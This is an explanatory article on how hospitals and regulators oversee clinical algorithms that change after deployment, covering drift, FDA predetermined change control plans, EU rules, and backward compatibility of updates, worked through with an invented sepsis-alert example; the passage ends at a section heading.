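# Overseeing clinical algorithms that change after deployment: what clinicians need and how hospitals can organise it

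## What changes when a clinical algorithm changes?

A clinical algorithm is a program that takes information about a patient and returns something for a clinician to use, such as a risk score, a mark on a scan or a draft letter. Many of these programs now use machine learning, which means their developers fitted them to the records of past patients instead of writing every rule by hand. Each program is tested before a hospital starts to use it, sometimes only by the vendor (the company that makes or supplies it). The results describe one version of the program on one set of patients. The program, the patients, the equipment and the habits of the staff can all change afterwards, so the results may no longer describe the program the hospital is using. Overseeing clinical algorithms means noticing such changes, judging whether they matter for patients and acting on them.

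### A sepsis alert in numbers

Take a hospital that admits 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs treatment within hours. A program reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, calculates a risk of sepsis and sends the nurse an alert when that risk passes a set value, the *alert threshold*. (The hospital, the program and all of their figures are invented, and for simplicity no patient sets off more than one alert.)

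The program flags 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis. That share, 80%, is its *sensitivity*. It does not flag 90% of the patients without sepsis, and this share is its *specificity*. Because 9,500 patients do not have sepsis, the 10% who are flagged produce 950 false alerts. Staff therefore get 1,350 alerts a year, a little under four a day, of which 400 are correct. The share of flagged patients who have the condition, here about 30%, is the *positive predictive value*.

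The people answering the alerts experience this last figure directly, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the program. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), therefore advises buyers to look at predictive values at the disease prevalence among their own patients before they look at sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy.

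The threshold is a setting, separate from the calculation that produces the risk. Suppose the hospital lowers it, and sensitivity rises to 90% while specificity falls to 80% (invented figures again). The program now catches 450 septic patients instead of 400, but it also produces 1,900 false alerts instead of 950, and the positive predictive value drops to 19%.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives an example in its digital-health glossary: if a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction have it. A badly calibrated model can still rank patients correctly. If all the risks were small and the model doubled them, the same patients would be at the top of the list, but far more patients would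 cross a fixed threshold of, say, 20%.

### Who starts a change, and who hears of it

The most familiar change is a new version from the vendor, which may have retrained the model, fixed a fault or added a function. The hospital's IT staff will know about the new version if the hospital has to install it, but if the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the hospital may not know until a notice arrives, and clinicians depend on someone passing that notice on. Some owners tell users directly. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a surgical risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons that shows a banner after an update, so that surgeons who see unfamiliar numbers have an explanation.

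A new version of an algorithm can have large effects. Brady and colleagues report that an update to a commercial breast-screening program changed the recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) so much that the program needed a new decision threshold. They warn hospitals not to assume that the improvement a manufacturer intended will occur in their own patients.

Hospitals also make changes themselves, by moving the threshold or by recalibrating, which means rescaling the predicted risks to fit local patients. Ward staff may not know about these changes. A trial at two breast-screening services of the UK's National Health Service shows why a hospital might want to move the threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report running Google's mammography program there in 2023,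 without letting its output affect anyone's care, at a threshold they had chosen on images from 2016. The program marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The mix of women varied a good deal from week to week, so the new threshold may not explain the whole fall. The old threshold had gone out of date even though the program still separated suspicious breasts from normal ones as well as it had on the older images, with an area under the curve (a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect) of 0.98 in both.

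A hospital cannot always make this kind of repair. Davis and colleagues point out that the licence for a proprietary model may prohibit local recalibration or retraining, and that poor documentation of how the vendor trained the model can limit the options further.

A *locked algorithm* gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. An *adaptive algorithm* changes its behaviour in response to new data after deployment, either automatically or through planned retraining. When the learning is automatic, the manufacturer fixes the learning procedure in advance, but nobody decides on each individual change. The program shifts as cases accumulate, so two identical patients a month apart may get different scores. Because there is no release to announce, someone in the hospital would have to read a log or measure the output to find out that the algorithm had changed.

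Learning from new cases can also make a tool worse. Davis and colleagues describe how this can happen because a tool works well. Suppose the sepsis alert fires, the doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops full sepsis. The record now shows an alert but no sepsis. A program retrained on enough such records will treat the warning signs as harmless. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, also describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model updated on recent patients can lose its performance on rare conditions or small groups that the new data hardly contain.

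Some products are built on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to a company other than the vendor. A tool that drafts discharge summaries might consist of such a model plus a prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor sends with every request. If the supplier replaces the model or the vendor rewords the prompt, every draft may come out differently even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything. The hospital relies on the vendor to report these changes, and the vendor relies on its supplier to report changes to the model.

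Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same radiology training examination questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation may not come from a change in the model, because language models can give different answers from one run to the next, but the cause makes little difference to a clinician who relies on the answer.

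In the United States, most of these products are not in the device regulator's records. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which used generative AI. The reason is partly legal. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the statutory definition of a device excludes software for administrative support. It also excludes decision-support software that meets certain criteria, one of which is that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

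### The same program with half the sepsis

The remaining kind of change needs no new software at all. *Drift* is a change in a tool's performance because patients, practice or data have changed while the program has not. Guan and colleagues sort its causes by what moves. Write X for the information that goes into the program and Y for the outcome it predicts:

- In *covariate shift* the inputs P(X) change and the meaning of a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. A model trained on elderly patients meets younger ones.
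- In *label shift* the frequency of the outcome P(Y) changes, while patients with the disease look as they did before, so P(X | Y) is constant. An outbreak does this.
- In *concept shift* P(Y | X) itself changes. After a new clinical guideline, the same patient may count as a case who did not count before.

The invented sepsis alert illustrates label shift. Suppose sepsis cases halve to 250, perhaps because the hospital has become better at preventing infections. The program still flags 80% of septic patients, now 200 people. If the 250 people who avoid sepsis still come in for other reasons, 9,750 patients do not have sepsis and 975 of them set off a false alert. (If those 250 people stay at home instead, the false alerts remain at 950.) The positive predictive value is then 200 out of 1,175, or 17%.

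| | As installed | Threshold lowered | Sepsis cases halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| True alerts | 400 | 450 | 200 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| False alerts | 950 | 1,900 | 975 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 19% | 17% |

The situations in the two right-hand columns would seem rather similar to a nurse who judges the tool by how often its alerts are right. But only one of them results from a decision by the hospital, which accepted more false alerts to find 50 more septic patients.

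The program also becomes miscalibrated and overestimates risk. The odds of sepsis before any test result have fallen from 500 : 9,500 to 250 : 9,750, which multiplies them by 0.49. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds are multiplied by the same factor. A patient whom the program still gives a 20% risk (odds of 0.25) now has odds of about 0.12, a true risk of roughly 11%. The ranking of patients by risk does not change. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underpredicts risk at a hospital with a 20% rate.

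All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which is optimistic. If better infection control mainly prevented the obvious cases, the remaining cases would be harder to detect, and sensitivity would fall too.

Drift is often a side effect of a decision made for unrelated reasons, such as buying a scanner or updating its software. In older screening images that Kelly and colleagues also analysed, Google's program recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) draws that conclusion from tests of one commercial algorithm on three devices in a Swiss screening programme. The radiology department knows that it has a new machine, and the infection team knows that sepsis is down, but they may not consider how these changes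 affect the algorithm.

### Why most devices are locked, and what the lock leaves open

The AI devices that regulators have authorised seldom keep learning once in use. Brady and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that every AI tool with regulatory approval up to then was static, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, still describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation.

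The main reason is the way approval works. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, the Congressional Research Service explains, and later changes generally call for a further submission. A program that keeps learning soon stops being the program that the agency reviewed. According to Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, many systems have their learning capability switched off at deployment to avoid a second approval, and the cost and paperwork of reassessment almost always deter retraining later. (Theirs is a perspective article, and it offers no count.)

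Other jurisdictions also favour locked algorithms, which do not keep learning during use. China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use and requires identical results from identical inputs, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports. The European Union has no explicit provision for approving self-learning devices, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. Even a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified future changes without a new application, need not involve continuous learning. The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a scarring disease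 of the lungs, used their plan for a planned update to a locked device, as *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes.

Locking a model fixes the relation between its inputs and outputs. It does not control which inputs the model receives or what happens to patients afterwards, and performance depends on all three. This is why the FDA can say in its glossary that locked models help to ensure consistent performance, while Brady and colleagues tell users to expect the performance of locked models to decline.

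There is decent evidence that clinical models get worse over time, though not uniformly. Guan and colleagues summarise a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks moved away from the actual rates. In another study, of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, four models that predicted death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse.

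### Two models in production at Vanderbilt

Studies like these mostly run a model on research data after the fact. In a working hospital, data can arrive later than the model's developers assumed, or in a different format. Davis and colleagues therefore studied two models running in the live record system of their own institution, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They compared the scores the system had stored at the time with patients' outcomes, month by month.

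LACE+ is a publicly available model that predicts readmission, and the hospital had calibrated it to its own patients. The researchers tracked the ratio of observed to expected readmissions, which is 1 when the model is right on average. For two and a half years the ratio moved up and down without a significant trend. In the final year it may have started to fall. A falling ratio can mean that the model now overestimates risk, or that the hospital has become better at preventing readmissions. It could also mean that more patients were being readmitted to other hospitals, which the data did not cover. The ratio is also a crude measure, because predictions that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the rest can cancel out and leave it at 1.

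The other model, VSAIL, which Vanderbilt developed itself, estimates the risk of suicidal behaviour. The measure for VSAIL was the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case. It is the inverse of the positive predictive value (for the invented sepsis alert as installed, it is 3.4). The monthly median was 19 during VSAIL's first year, then jumped in February 2021 to a median of 136 from that point on. The positive predictive value therefore fell from about 5% to 0.7%.

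The model had not changed, but the hospital had begun to apply it to a much broader group of patients, in whom suicidal behaviour was presumably rarer. Among the patients it was originally used for, the median was 22, close to where it started. Neither model therefore gives clear evidence that a locked algorithm deteriorates with age, and two models at one centre could not settle that question. The work needed to find each true case with VSAIL rose sevenfold because of a decision about where to use the tool. Davis and colleagues say that screening at the higher figure may still be feasible, but that the team running the model should weigh it against the costs and look more closely at particular clinics and groups of patients.

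## Who approves a change before it reaches the clinic?

Most AI devices stay locked because a significant change requires the manufacturer to seek regulatory review again. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is significant. In the United States, a company generally needs a new submission to the FDA if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the company concludes that no submission is necessary, it records the change in its own quality system and releases the new version without prior FDA review.

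Going back to the regulator can be a frequent event. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report that 1,678 devices had come through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, by the end of 2024. Their makers had filed 53,315 supplements, which are applications to change an approved device. That is about 32 per device. (The article prints an average of 3,177, which looks like a slipped decimal point. The count covers devices of every kind, with or without AI.)

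A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance. When the manufacturer applies to sell the device, it describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another application, as long as it keeps to the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. It is optional, so a manufacturer can still apply for each change separately.

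The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it replaced in August 2025 with a new version under the same title. Both versions recommend three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Much of the detail below comes from *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar in which FDA staff explained the earlier version.

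### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the changes. FDA staff advised manufacturers to include only a few, each specific enough to test. A change has to leave the device's intended use as it was, and should normally leave the patients and conditions it is meant for as they were too. Staff gave these examples of changes that may be suitable:

- retraining the model on new data of the same kind, from the same population, to improve its performance;
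- accepting the same input from a new source, such as another make of scanner, or in limited cases a new type of input;
- extending the device's authorised use to a particular subgroup of the original population, once the company has enough data on that subgroup.

The manufacturer also has to state how each change will reach the devices. A change is *manual* if a person must act, review or decide at some step. It is *automatic* if the software implements it on its own, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. A change is *global* if every copy of the device gets it, and *local* if different sites get different versions, for example when the vendor retrains the model on each hospital's patient data. According to a law-firm alert, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, on Mondaq), the August 2025 version of the guidance also covers how often updates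 may occur.

Hospitals have reason to ask whether an update is manual and global or automatic and local. After a manual, global update, someone at the vendor has reviewed the new version, and other hospitals are running it too. After an automatic, local update, the hospital may have the only copy, and perhaps nobody reviewed it before it went live. The FDA is willing to consider plans for such changes. Its staff suggested that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go, and urged them to discuss automatic or local changes with the agency before submitting an application.

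In the *modification protocol*, the manufacturer explains how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result, release the update and tell users about it for every change on the list. The protocol also sets the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve before release. Staff recommended a table linking each change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

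In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of all the changes together, and of their effects on the rest of the device. The FDA wants each modified version compared with the device as it was before any modifications, to guard against a slow decline. If the vendor of the invented sepsis alert only had to show that each version's sensitivity was within three percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could all pass and together lower sensitivity from 80% to 65%. The alert would then catch 325 of the hospital's 500 septic patients a year instead of 400.

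The FDA has a similar safeguard for competitors. Many devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has a PCCP, the newcomer must compare itself with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. (A modified version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a 510(k) of its own.)

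### When the plan is not enough

Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer checks that the description of modifications includes each change, that it made the change by the methods in the protocol, and that the results meet the criteria. If so, it documents the change and releases it.

FDA staff illustrated this with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. In their example, the plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection by retraining the system, provided that sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without a submission. The manufacturer then wants a version that works with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not cover this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to make a submission.

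The sepsis alert can show where the boundaries lie. Suppose that the FDA has authorised it as a device, with a plan that lets the vendor retrain the model on newer records of adult inpatients. In testing, sensitivity must be at least 80% and specificity at least 90%. (The plan and the test results are invented.)

| What the vendor wants to release | In the plan? | Meets the criteria? | What follows |
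|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model with sensitivity 83%, specificity 91% | Yes | Yes | Vendor documents and releases it |
| Retrained model with sensitivity 88%, specificity 87% | Yes | No | Probably a new submission |
| The existing model, now for children as well | No | Does not apply | Probably a new submission |
| A spelling correction in the help menu | Does not need to be | Does not apply | Vendor documents and releases it |

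A hospital might want the model with 88% sensitivity, because it would catch 440 septic patients a year instead of 400, though it would also give 285 more false alerts. But the vendor promised a specificity of 90%, and the plan does not allow the vendor to accept lower specificity in return for higher sensitivity.

The table includes "probably" because sources differ slightly on this point. The alert by Brown and Szewczyk, as copied on Mondaq, states without qualification that a change will need a new submission if it falls outside the plan or does not meet the plan's criteria. FDA staff said the manufacturer would first assess the change under the ordinary rules, as if there were no plan. They expected most such changes to need a submission, since a plan should only contain changes that would have needed one anyway.

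A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA to revise a plan or to add one to a device already on the market. If the two cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

### Fibresolve, version 1 and version 2

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that doctors have to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases. It is meant to help them do this before they resort to an invasive test such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised version 1 together with a PCCP in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, describe what the company did next in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

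Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath), and combines the two models' outputs. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1. This change goes well beyond retraining on new data, because it adds new inputs and a new type of model. Under the plan, the company could make it without another submission.

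The plan specified which types of change were allowed and which tests a new version had to pass. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be *non-inferior*, meaning that the company had to show, with reasonable statistical confidence, that neither measure was 10 or more percentage points lower than in version 1. The company could not train the model on data from any patient in the test set.

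Both versions then analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF, at two US centres. Specialists had discussed each case to reach a diagnosis, and had tissue samples for nearly 95% of the patients. The patient counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
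| Patients without IPF wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 | 26 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 54.0% | 58.7% |

Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 passed because even the lower end of that interval is far from a loss of 10 points. It also passed on specificity, where the interval ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7. Both intervals include zero, so the test does not show that version 2 is better, and the researchers describe the gains as modest. In the 137 patients with the thin-slice diagnostic scans the product is designed for, version 2 found one more case of IPF and raised two fewer false alarms.

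Because both versions were tested on the same patients, any difference must come from the software. The versions gave different answers for 10 of the 300 patients. The answer is either yes or no, so one version must be right whenever they disagree. The totals imply that version 2 was right for eight of these patients and version 1 for two, which means the update also introduced two errors that version 1 had not made.

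(The researchers report a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison. That seems to come from comparing how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 both times, rather than how often each was right. A split of eight to two gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could still be chance.)

This is decent evidence that the update did no great harm, but weaker evidence of how well the product works now. The company had already tested version 1 on the same 300 patients, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a new external validation. They are surely right that a fixed set of known cases is much more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision, but it cannot show how the product performs with today's scanners and patients. The update also did not help with the hardest cases. Among patients whose lung function was still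 good, both versions identified only 11.8% of those with IPF.

For 29 of the 300 patients, nobody had recorded a forced vital capacity, so the fallback, version 1, produced the assessment. In a clinic that has installed version 2, the model used for a patient can therefore depend on whether someone entered the result of this breathing test.

A margin of 10 points would be lenient for some other tools. Suppose the sepsis alert's plan had used that margin, with no other criteria, and a new version was actually five points worse on both measures. The new version would probably pass a test on several hundred septic patients and many more without sepsis. The hospital would then miss 25 more septic patients a year and get 475 more false alerts. Anyone deciding whether to accept an update under a PCCP would therefore want to know the margin as well as whether the new version passed.

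### How many devices have a plan, and what outsiders can see of it

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The number is growing. Carvalho and colleagues had counted only 15 AI devices with a plan by the end of 2024, though the two teams may have counted differently.

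Dabek and colleagues say the low figure may reflect a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be the rule that a company with an older device has to make a new submission to get a plan. That is only worth the trouble if the company expects to make several significant changes later, and it also has to know what they will be.

The researchers also checked what each plan's public record contained:

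| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures are higher than one might expect, but they show only whether an element was present, not whether the public description is detailed enough for a hospital to use. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance a new version must achieve. A hospital could check an update against those criteria if the manufacturer had published them in full.

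*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, scored the public documents of 34 devices with such plans (PCCPs) against eight items from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's database differed from the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. The results need some caution because the preprint has not been peer reviewed and one percentage in its abstract does not match the counts beside it. Still, given what the summaries leave out, a hospital cannot assume that a vendor has promised to watch for drift just because its device has a PCCP.

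### The European position

In the European Union, most AI devices need an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks whether a device meets the legal requirements. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a "significant change" to the device can require a new assessment. The cost of reassessment is another reason to keep models locked, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) note in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

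Under the EU's AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count. This exception resembles a PCCP, but the EU gives much less detail on how to use it. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act leaves unclear how large a change has to be, and offers nothing as concrete as the FDA's account of what a plan may contain. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

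This test will not apply to manufacturers of AI devices until August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for these devices. The law also lets the Commission limit some of the requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, with detailed rules due by August 2027.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed putting PCCPs into device law itself. A manufacturer could then submit a plan with its application and make the planned changes without a new authorisation. As of 26 August 2026 this was still a proposal, and a committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device manufacturer Philips, welcome the idea but doubt that it will do much for programs that learn continuously, because a plan covers only what the manufacturer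 can foresee when it applies. They add that in the United States, the flexibility a manufacturer gets in practice depends on what the regulator will accept.

### Changes that no device regulator reviews

A PCCP covers changes that the manufacturer makes. It does not apply when a hospital lowers the threshold of its sepsis alert within the range the vendor allows, or when a hospital starts using a model on many more patients, as Vanderbilt did with its suicide-risk model. Such an expansion may affect staff more than a new version would.

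Other tools fall outside the review, including administrative software and qualifying decision support, which US law does not count as devices. The FDA has updated its guidance on decision support, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) briefly summarises it. The FDA considers whether the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and whether the software is meant to support that person's judgement or to replace or direct it.

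A sepsis tool might or might not qualify for this exclusion. It would have a stronger case for counting as decision support if it listed the findings behind its suggestion and gave the nurse time to consider them than if it showed only a score and an instruction to call the emergency team. Two products that do much the same job may therefore have had very different outside review. A tool that qualifies for the exclusion needs no FDA authorisation for its first version or for later ones, whether a record-system vendor or the hospital's own data team built it.

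The EU exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from the usual conformity assessment, provided that no equivalent product is on the market and the hospital does not sell the device or pass it on. The Commission's proposal would let hospitals transfer these devices to one another for reasons of patient health or safety, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears.

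Freyer and colleagues see advantages for hospitals that want to develop their own tools, but they think the conditions are weak for software. A developer can make a program look different from its competitors by adding a feature, and can claim that almost any medical program serves patient health. A company might even supply software that runs under a hospital's responsibility, and so reach patients without an assessment of its own. For up to ten years, the hospital could keep using a program that no notified body had examined, next to a commercial product that had been through the full procedure.

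### When another company owns the model

All the plans described so far assume that the manufacturer decides when its device changes. If the device is built on a foundation model, the model's supplier can change the device too. The EU's AI Act obliges the supplier to give the manufacturer the documentation it needs, but Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that a supplier may fail to do so. The manufacturer would still have to comply with the law and might have no contractual means of getting the information, so Khan and Saeed recommend settling this in the purchase contract.

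On 18 August 2026, the FDA raised the problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is open for comment until 19 October 2026. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

In its discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect a change to a third-party model and judge whether it affects the safety or effectiveness of their device. The agency wants comments on mechanisms such as contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A contract might require the supplier to give notice before replacing a model. A technical control might be a fixed set of test cases that the manufacturer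 runs every week to detect unannounced changes.

The FDA also asks how much review such a change should get. Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A PCCP is one option in between. The FDA's PCCP guidance already applies to generative devices, but staff said in the 2025 webinar that the agency has no recommendations specific to those devices.

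It is unclear how well a PCCP would fit. The FDA wants the manufacturer to describe each change specifically and in advance, but a manufacturer can hardly predict how another company will change its model. The plan could instead set out the tests that any replacement must pass. That would work only if the manufacturer could keep the old model running during the tests, which also depends on the supplier. The tests would also have to cover a lot, because a product that drafts free text can go wrong in many more ways than one that answers yes or no.

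Another idea in the paper is a voluntary file in which the model's supplier gives confidential information directly to the FDA. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications, with the supplier's permission. This might help the FDA review a device whose maker knows little about the underlying model. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device, and hospitals would presumably not see the file.

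The FDA is also considering whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a generative device if stronger monitoring followed, and it asks who should share the monitoring. More of the safety evidence would then come after clinicians have started using the device.

Covington's lawyers expect that formal policy could take months or years, and cite PCCPs as a precedent. The FDA first suggested PCCPs in a 2019 discussion paper and issued its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. But it authorised the first plans as early as 2020, through decisions on individual devices.

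## Why can a more accurate version make care worse?

The tests a new version must pass before release mostly measure totals, such as how many of 500 septic patients it catches. Two versions with similar totals can catch different patients. Clinicians who have used a tool for months have some idea which patients it gets wrong, and they check those patients more carefully. An update can make that knowledge out of date even if it makes the tool more accurate.

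Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a program to decide which patients should get extra support after discharge to avoid readmission. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these errors, so she may keep trusting the program on those patients.

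### Forty patients the old sepsis alert would have caught

Suppose the vendor of the invented sepsis alert releases version 2. Version 1 flagged 400 of the hospital's 500 septic patients. Version 2 flags 420, but version 1 would have flagged only 360 of them.

| | Version 2 flags | Version 2 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 flagged | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Version 1 missed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
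| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%. Bansal and colleagues measure the other effect of an update with a *compatibility* score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that version 1 gets right)

Among the septic patients, C is 360 ÷ 400, or 0.90. A score of 1 would mean that version 2 makes no new errors.

Whether the update helps patients depends on what staff do for those the program does not flag. Suppose staff know which kinds of patient version 1 tends to miss, watch them closely and find half of those it misses. (These figures are invented too.) The program and the staff together then find 400 + 50 = 450 septic patients a year. After the update, the program finds 420, and staff find 20 of the 40 whom neither version flags. Staff find only 4 of the 40 newly missed patients, because they are used to version 1 flagging such patients. The total is now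 444, so the hospital misses six more septic patients a year even though the program is more accurate.

The update can make care worse partly because staff would have found 30 of the 60 newly flagged patients anyway, so flagging them adds only 30. If staff find 10 of the 40 newly missed patients, the total number found stays the same. If they learn to watch these patients as closely as the others, they find 20, and the total rises to 460. The harm therefore lasts until staff learn where version 2 fails.

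A hospital that asks a vendor for a compatibility score should ask for a separate score for patients with the disease, because the same 40 missed patients barely lower the score for the whole hospital. If version 2 is still right about all 8,550 patients whom version 1 correctly did not flag, the whole-hospital score is 8,910 ÷ 8,950, or 0.996.

The lung program Fibresolve gives a real example. Version 1 was right about 222 of the 300 test patients. Version 2 was wrong about two of those 222, which gives a compatibility of 0.99 across all patients. Version 2 contains version 1 as one of its two models, which may be why the versions agreed so often.

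### A game with an updated assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by hiring people online to play a game in which they labelled boxes on an assembly line as defective or not, with advice from a program called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. Players could only learn when to trust Marvin, whose errors followed a rule, for example that it was wrong about blue squares.

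For each box, a player could accept Marvin's answer or ask for the correct one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while asking earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to work out which boxes Marvin got wrong.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, three groups received a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, which made errors only on some of the boxes Marvin had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which also made errors on boxes Marvin used to get right. The compatible update raised players' earnings. Players with the incompatible update earned less than those who kept the old, less accurate version, because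 they had to learn the pattern of errors again. Their results later stabilised.

The payments help to explain this. A player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a box with the old version and 3.4 cents with the new one, a gain of at most 0.2 cents a box. One unexpected error therefore cost as much as the new version could add over 80 boxes, and only 75 boxes were left in the game.

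It is hard to know how far this applies to a ward. The game may exaggerate the effect, because nurses can examine the patient, while players could judge a box only by paying for the answer. But players learned at once whether Marvin had been right. A nurse may find out only days later that a patient without an alert had sepsis, and relearning would then take much longer.

### Training a new version to keep the old one's successes

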